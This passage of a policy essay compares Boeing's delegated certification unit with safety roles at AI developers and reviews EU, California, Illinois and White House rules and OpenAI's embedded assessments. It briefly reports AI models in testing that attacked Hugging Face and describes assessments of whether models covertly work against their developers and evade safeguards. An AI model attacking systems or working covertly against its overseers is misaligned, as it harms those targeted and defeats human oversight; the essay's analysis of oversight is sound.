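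In these cases, people close to the design asked the right question early, which supports one part of the argument for using insiders. But the FAA could not act on a concern that stayed inside Boeing. The representatives may have feared the consequences of telling the FAA or may have accepted their colleagues' answers, but the accounts of these episodes do not show which.

A more independent representative might not have stopped the design either. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, treats this as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed. If the rules allow a dangerous design, someone who applies them honestly may approve it. Better reporting lines do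 not fix this problem, which Bromley and Powell would call a gap between means and ends.

### Surveys of undue pressure, 2016 to 2022

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part, and 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had encountered it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the committee's investigation, wrote in a letter that 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

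The committee gave no response rate with these figures, so the share among all representatives could be higher or lower. Bloomberg noted that the survey covered people working on a range of airliners, so it does not measure pressure on the MAX in particular. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised to Congress that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. That is compatible with the other results, because employees can know how to report pressure and still expect to suffer for doing so. A company that asked only whether employees knew how to report it would have concluded that it had no problem.

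The FAA's own survey was much smaller. Between May and July 2021, the agency interviewed 32 of the roughly 1,400 people then in the unit, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, reported that 35% (about 11 people) raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. Even if the FAA had picked the 32 at random, the share in the whole unit could plausibly have been anywhere from a fifth to a half.

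In the interviews, several members said the pressure was not necessarily overt, and one said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." In the comments included in the FAA's letter, no member alleged that anyone had broken safety rules. The FAA evidently recognised the limits of 32 interviews, because it planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 members (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

A survey that Boeing commissioned in 2022 has the highest response rate, with 71% of just over 1,000 engineers replying, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. About 24% of respondents, or some 170 people, feared retaliation. On interference by management, 49% thought it had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had become worse.

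Boeing compared these results with its 2019 survey, in which 44% reported undue pressure and 37% feared retaliation. The fall from 37% to 24% in three years may overstate the improvement, because the second crash happened in 2019 and fear may have been unusually high that year. The 24% is only about five percentage points below the 29% who worried about consequences in 2016, and the questions may not have been identical. It seems that conditions improved somewhat after 2019, but that a substantial minority of the people certifying Boeing's aircraft still thought that doing so honestly could harm their careers.

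### The 2020 law and Boeing's new reporting lines

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law required the FAA to make large manufacturers adopt a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. The system had to include a code of ethics making safety the organisation's highest priority. The panel remarked that it may be hard to regulate how a company puts that commitment into practice. The law also required the panel's review, which probably did more to inform outsiders about the unit.

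In 2021, Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business units and placed it under a new chief aerospace safety officer. In 2022, it added an ombudsperson, a neutral third party who advises members on work-related concerns. This structure resembles the one Hopkins recommends for hazardous industries, in which specialists work alongside the business units but do not report to them.

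The panel examined the results between March 2023 and February 2024. Its members held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour with Boeing and FAA employees, studied seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. They concluded that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Some Boeing employees who raised concerns noticed changes in their leaders' behaviour or received new assignments they had not asked for.

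Boeing had only partly put the new reporting lines into practice. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures that the panel read also described the old structure. This is a clear case of decoupling, because the organisation chart made the engineers look more independent than they were. However, the change was fairly recent and Boeing was still carrying it out.

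The panel also found that managers who decided on pay and discipline might investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain, whereas Anthropic at least sends reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. Boeing employees doubted that the company's online reporting system was anonymous, and most preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved the concerns employees raised with managers.

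The panel does not report what share of its interviewees feared retaliation, so its findings do not add a figure to the series of survey percentages. Some interviewees also said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. But the panel could compare the organisation chart with how engineers in several places described their work, which a questionnaire rarely allows.

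When the panel asked for data showing whether Boeing's measures to protect the unit worked, Boeing supplied none, and panel members concluded that it was not actively monitoring the measures. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual incentive award for 2022. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict weak attention to safety from an incentive that small, although the award was only one part of executives' pay and they had other reasons to avoid another crash.

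In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. Seven were for the FAA alone, including one that its managers be made to consult their own oversight team before deciding a disputed point of regulation. FAA staff had told the panel that managers sometimes reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both that team and the unit's members without consulting either. When that happens, a member gains little by having resisted pressure from Boeing.

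Later evidence on the restructuring is mostly discouraging. The case of the pressured signature happened at least two years after the restructuring began. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) also published a result from a May 2024 Boeing survey, in which only 47% of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept to its standards under schedule pressure. The survey was not specific to the unit, but it suggests that the colleagues who send work to the unit were still under pressure to hurry, which a new supervisor for the unit's members would not change.

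The FAA also used penalties and shorter approvals. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million over allegations of undue pressure on members in South Carolina, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. The following year the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five, and asked for specific improvements in protecting members from interference. These steps kept Boeing's managers' attention on the problem, but the fines are very small for a company of its size, and pressure on at least one member continued.

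### How the FAA took back certificates and returned them

The FAA's strongest measure was to do part of the unit's work itself. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787, which had production defects. Boeing kept its other delegated tasks. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it promised to review each newly built aircraft in person (FAA, 2020).

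Using FAA inspectors in place of Boeing employees works more directly than a new reporting line, because a Boeing manager cannot threaten an FAA inspector's salary. But this remedy covered only the last stage of production, and it would not have caught MCAS, which was part of the approved design. It also took up inspectors who could have been looking for faults earlier on the line.

FAA officials tried to return certification authority to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria, that problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for the 787 was based on three inspections. In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, which ended the attempt.

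The FAA was more careful the next time it let Boeing issue certificates. From 29 September 2025, the two took alternating weeks to issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the FAA saw "comparable production quality findings" whichever of them had issued the certificates. It therefore let Boeing issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, while continuing its own inspections and audits (FAA, 2026). In May 2025, it had also renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for another three years.

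The alternating weeks are the closest the unit has come to an experiment. Both groups certified the same types of aircraft during the same months, so a large difference between their results would have suggested that Boeing's certifiers were more lenient. But the announcement gave no counts and did not define "comparable". Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so they had reason to be strict. If pressure leads to a bad signature on one aircraft in 500, the problem could easily go undetected in eight months of alternating weeks.

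The comparison also measured aircraft quality, not whether members felt free to refuse to sign. Pressure on members can go unnoticed for a long time, because it does no visible harm while the aircraft are good. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the certification work as crucial to Boeing's plans to raise production and improve its finances, so the incentive to sign quickly is likely to grow. Another anonymous survey of the unit, a year or two after July 2026, would test its independence better than the quality figures alone.

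### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation first point out that Boeing's engineers know its designs in more detail than an outsider could, and can see where a calculation depends on a doubtful assumption. The representative who asked about the MCAS sensor in 2015 is a good example, even though the question did not change the design.

The FAA also lacks the staff to replace these Boeing employees. View from the Wing reports that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, fewer than 100 of whom have usually worked directly on Boeing, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. These are a blogger's figures, but Stars and Stripes also reported that the FAA had too few people to carry out full safety reviews itself. If the FAA had to make every finding with its present staff, it would either delay aircraft for a long time or examine each finding very briefly. Hurried FAA inspectors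 might well miss more problems than experienced Boeing engineers would, despite the engineers' conflict of interest.

Delegation has also lasted for decades, during which flying became much safer. The arrangement can therefore coexist with a very good safety record, but the improvement can't be credited to delegation, because aircraft, training and accident investigation also improved over those years. The expert panel recommended protecting the unit's members better and doing more to keep experienced ones, and it did not recommend abolishing the unit. That seems right for an industry with a capable regulator, provided the regulator is willing to take tasks back when the company misuses them.

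### What does not carry over to AI developers

The main difference is that a regulator backs the Boeing employee. A unit member who refuses a certificate acts with the FAA's legal authority, and the FAA can fine the company, shorten its authorisation or send its own inspectors. An AI developer's safety officer usually gets the authority to refuse a model from a policy that the company wrote and can change. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general give its committee somewhat firmer support, but neither attorney general has engineers who could take over the reviews if the committee failed.

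The evidence from Boeing is worrying for AI developers because roughly two in five respondents in 2016 reported undue pressure, even with a licensing regulator and a legal duty of independence. Staff at an AI developer could report less pressure, since many joined because they cared about safety, but they would have fewer places to turn if their employer did press them.

Aviation also has agreed technical standards. A unit member compares evidence with a written regulation and can tell a manager which requirement the design fails to meet. A junior engineer can rely on that requirement when arguing with a senior one. An officer judging whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities often has no such rule, as Anthropic acknowledged when it called its assessments subjective. A colleague can present almost any refusal as excessive caution, and the officer may struggle to prove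 otherwise.

The methods for checking how well this role works apply only partly to AI developers. Boeing builds many copies of the same aircraft (52 MAX jets a month in early 2019), so the FAA could compare weeks when Boeing employees certified them with alternate weeks when its own inspectors did. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, each different from the last. It would do better to have its own staff and an outside evaluator judge the same model separately, and to record where they disagreed before either saw the other's conclusion.

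AI developers could run similar surveys about pressure at little cost, but anonymity is much easier to protect among 1,000 unit members than in a safety team of 12. An outside body could survey staff at several developers and publish only the combined results. The people with the most authority would still be hard to survey anonymously, because each company would have only one responsible scaling officer to respond.

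## What new rules require, and whom Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have named

Safety staff at AI developers lack the regulator's backing that Boeing's certifiers have, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a California law, an Illinois law and a White House accord now set expectations from outside the company. A company could meet such expectations just by naming someone, unless it is also expected to give that person authority, time and independence. The EU code is the most demanding of the four and directly addresses second jobs.

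### The separate monitor in the EU code

The code of practice helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website, reproduces the final text of 10 July 2025. Signatories promise in Commitment 8 to define "clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" at every level of the organisation, and to give appropriate resources to the people responsible.

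Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that counts as compliance:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees the company's management of the risks.
- Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, "own" the risks and have to manage them.
- At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and has charge of risk assessments.
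- Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole system is adequate.

The monitoring executive "must not also be responsible for" research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk.

The code therefore requires some safety roles to be dual-hatted. It makes a head of research responsible for dealing with risks, because that person hears of problems early and can change the work. It also requires an executive who is not responsible for finishing a model to assess the risks separately. This is close to Hopkins's design for hazardous industries. Data protection law reaches a similar result through a test of whether officers would have to review their own decisions, but the code's rule is easier to apply because it names the incompatible jobs.

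Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code in July 2025. Under this arrangement, a chief science officer who serves as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could own the risks but could not be the monitoring executive. The same applies to Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety. Neither company is necessarily breaking the code, because each could give the monitoring to another executive. Measure 8.1 also lets companies allocate responsibilities to suit their structure, and the code presumes that an arrangement with a separate monitor is adequate but does not require it. In small and medium-sized companies, the monitor may have other duties.

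Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with a risk responsibility. Including computing power is sensible after the dispute over the Superalignment team's share of it. But the amounts need only be "appropriate" for the risks, and the measure sets no minimum hours. The GDPR doesn't set minimum hours either, and some data protection officers get very little time as a result.

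Measure 8.1 also gives the monitoring executive no veto. Under Commitment 4, the signatory must decide whether to proceed with a model based on whether its risks are acceptable, so a chief executive could read the monitor's unfavourable assessment and still proceed. By the time the company puts the model on the market, it must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report that justifies accepting the risks and describes how the company made the decision. The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. If the descriptions are frank, they will give the regulator the record of use that outsiders lack at every developer discussed so far. But a company could also write that its leadership "considered all relevant input", which would hide any disagreement.

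The code also addresses the fear of speaking up, though less firmly. Under Measure 8.3, signatories are to promote a healthy risk culture. Examples include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and not demoting, suing or giving poor appraisals to people who report risks to the authorities. The surveys would be equivalent to those at Boeing, and the example about incentives partly covers the pay problem that the X-FAB judgment left out. But these are only examples, and a signatory could promote a healthy risk culture in other ways.

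California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has sued OpenAI, lends some support to the emphasis on culture. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times. This is a litigant's allegation, but if he is right, appointing a chief risk officer would solve only part of the problem.

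Signing the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls, began a year later. The Commission could therefore ask a signatory who its monitoring executive is and what else that person does.

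### Published frameworks in California and audits in Illinois

California's law requires large AI developers to publish their governance controls rather than adopt a prescribed structure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). In the wording of the bill digest on CalMatters, the law mainly requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models. The framework must detail, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks and institutes "internal governance controls", according to another law firm, ZwillGen.

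A developer could meet that last requirement, to describe its internal governance publicly, by describing either a full-time safety chief with a veto or a research director who chairs a monthly meeting. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature reasons that greater transparency can advance accountability. Brookings interprets the law as a first step that builds evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

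The word "implement" gives the law more force than a duty to publish alone. A company that promises its safety officer 20 hours a week for the role, but lets product launches use up that time, has arguably failed to implement its framework. This gives companies a reason not to promise specific hours, and lawyers who review a draft framework may well advise describing the role vaguely. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which may help a part-time safety reviewer more than the governance clause does, since the reviewer's manager often decides their next promotion.

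Illinois adds an outside check through Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the act as requiring a published framework that covers internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. Those internal risks matter because the models that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still in testing. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the act also creates confidential channels for employees to report safety concerns.

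The audits Illinois requires are new in American law. According to Latham & Watkins, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually, which neither California nor New York requires. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Wilson Sonsini, the provisions on frameworks and audits do not take effect until 1 January 2028.

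The audits will reveal more about safety roles if developers make specific promises in their frameworks. An auditor can compare a promise of protected hours with calendars and staffing records, or check whether a named officer approved each release. If a developer promises only "senior oversight", the auditor can confirm little more than that a senior person attended a meeting. Such audits are good at finding decoupling between policy and practice but, like the yearly outside review that Anthropic has promised, they would probably miss cases where an officer judged the evidence too generously.

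The fines are also far smaller than the cost of a delay. Anthropic's annualised revenue is in the tens of billions of dollars, and at $30 billion a year it would take in $3 million in less than an hour. A developer may worry more about a bad audit becoming public, since the act sets requirements for publishing audit results.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

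The companies committed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and see that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent board committee will oversee the controls and receive reports from both the internal team and the outside assessor.

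On paper, the Accord calls for more than a named officer. Companies are supposed to "empower" the internal team, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the team is expected to make sure any problem it finds is addressed. The team also has a route to the board, which would help if an executive ignored it. But the published accounts of the four layers do not mention working hours or any rule against the head of the team also running research. OpenAI's present structure could satisfy this layer as easily as a fully separate department could.

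The board committee's independence will depend on how much the board allows. OpenAI can cite its Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt releases. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so directors who regularly opposed him could lose their seats. Anthropic's founders have a similar advantage in a serious dispute with its Trust.

The Accord has no legal force, although the signatories accepted that its measures might one day become law. Business Standard adds that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree standards, so they will be setting the standards for their own assessment. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the president called the approach corporate "self-policing". The Accord may still have some effect, because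 employees and journalists can hold chief executives to commitments they have signed publicly.

| Instrument | What it asks of safety roles | Legal force | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Commitment 8 | Defined responsibilities and appropriate resources; a monitoring executive who does not run research or products is the presumed standard | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
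| California SB 53 | A published and implemented framework that covers internal governance | Binding | 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A framework that covers internal governance, checked by an annual outside audit | Binding, with fines of up to $3 million | 1 January 2027 for most provisions, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| White House Accord | An empowered internal team, an outside assessor and an independent board committee | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

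### Councils, leaders and risk owners

Google, Meta and xAI all signed the Accord. In July 2025 Google signed the whole EU code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign. All three have filled their safety roles differently from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, uses councils of senior staff. In April 2025 it said that its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. The council works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility.

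Legg and Ibrahim therefore held their safety duties alongside other large jobs, whereas responsibility was King's main job. Pairing her with the chief operating officer may have worked well, because King had time for the subject and the chief operating officer had the rank to get a busy team's attention. An operations chief also has less of a personal stake in a particular model than its lead researcher. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports giving each task to one person, and a council makes it harder to tell who let a bad decision through. Google DeepMind described the councils as recommending, evaluating and advising, which are weaker powers than blocking a release.

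Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, relied on senior decision-makers to review a model's risk assessment, to which internal and external researchers contributed. It did not name the decision-makers. If they were the executives in charge of Meta's AI products, they would have been risk owners in the EU code's sense, and someone else would still have had to monitor them.

In a draft framework the same month, xAI proposed risk owners, each responsible for reducing the risk in one area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. Giving each area to one person makes responsibility clearer than sharing it across a council, and an employee who discovers a biological risk knows whom to tell. But the draft didn't name the owners, so nobody outside xAI can look up their other jobs, whom they report to, or whether they still work there.

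None of the three descriptions from 2025 gives an example of a release that changed because of a council chair, a reviewing executive or a risk owner. They explain who would consider a problem, as Anthropic's policy does for its officer, but not what happened when one arose. Google DeepMind's description is the most useful to outsiders because it includes names and titles, so a journalist or regulator at least knows whom to ask.

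The companies could easily add the missing information. xAI could publish each owner's title and the share of their time reserved for the role, and Meta could list the job titles of the people who take part in its leadership review. Google DeepMind could report how many projects its councils sent back for changes each year, without describing any unreleased product.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

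Outside assessors can find out things a company does not publish. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with an employee's access. Ten days later OpenAI set out the conditions it wanted. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed four areas for testing and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

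On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on their task, assessors can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to some of the staff responsible.

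Apollo has the most substantial assignment. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. If all six work full time, they will have about 500 working days in total. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total.

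METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI runs on a model's alignment after training. Both assignments check the work of OpenAI's own safety staff. METR may find failures that the staff's monitoring missed, and Transluce may find that the staff's tests do not measure what they are supposed to. Either result would reveal the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe, which an audit of procedures would overlook.

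Goodfire's assignment is harder to count as independent assurance. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the assignment looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but helping a developer improve its models is a different job from assessing them.

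Critics object mainly to the gap between these terms and Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

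That last condition would discourage the employees an assessor most needs to hear from. A junior researcher who thinks a manager buried a test result would have to tell the company before speaking to the assessor. Staff may see the risk as real. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. He does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" All three see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but they also know from the inside how such negotiations work.

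Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessment team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read the article's conclusions with some care. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was less extensive than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's when studying the same questions.

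In response to the criticism, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance for frontier models, wrote that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that OpenAI expects the relationships to deepen. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

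This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, since a company has good grounds to keep some trade secrets and private messages from visitors, and no law forced OpenAI to admit visitors at all. But it does little to justify departing from the original promise. Altman chose the comparison with an employee, and the company could have kept to it or explained why it had changed its mind.

Apollo's publication rules are better than the critics' summary suggests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an employee said that a manager had overruled a request to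 stop a training run, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report, but readers might still learn that it had declined to confirm a relevant statement.

Apollo would come across such a statement only by chance, however, because it is there to study models. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors could therefore finish without learning whether Glaese, or the head of safety who reports to her, can delay a launch that the research department wants. The closest planned work is a second assessment by Transluce, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend it to include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. Transluce could then ask for a list of every recent launch in which safety staff requested more time, showing who decided and how many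 days the staff got.
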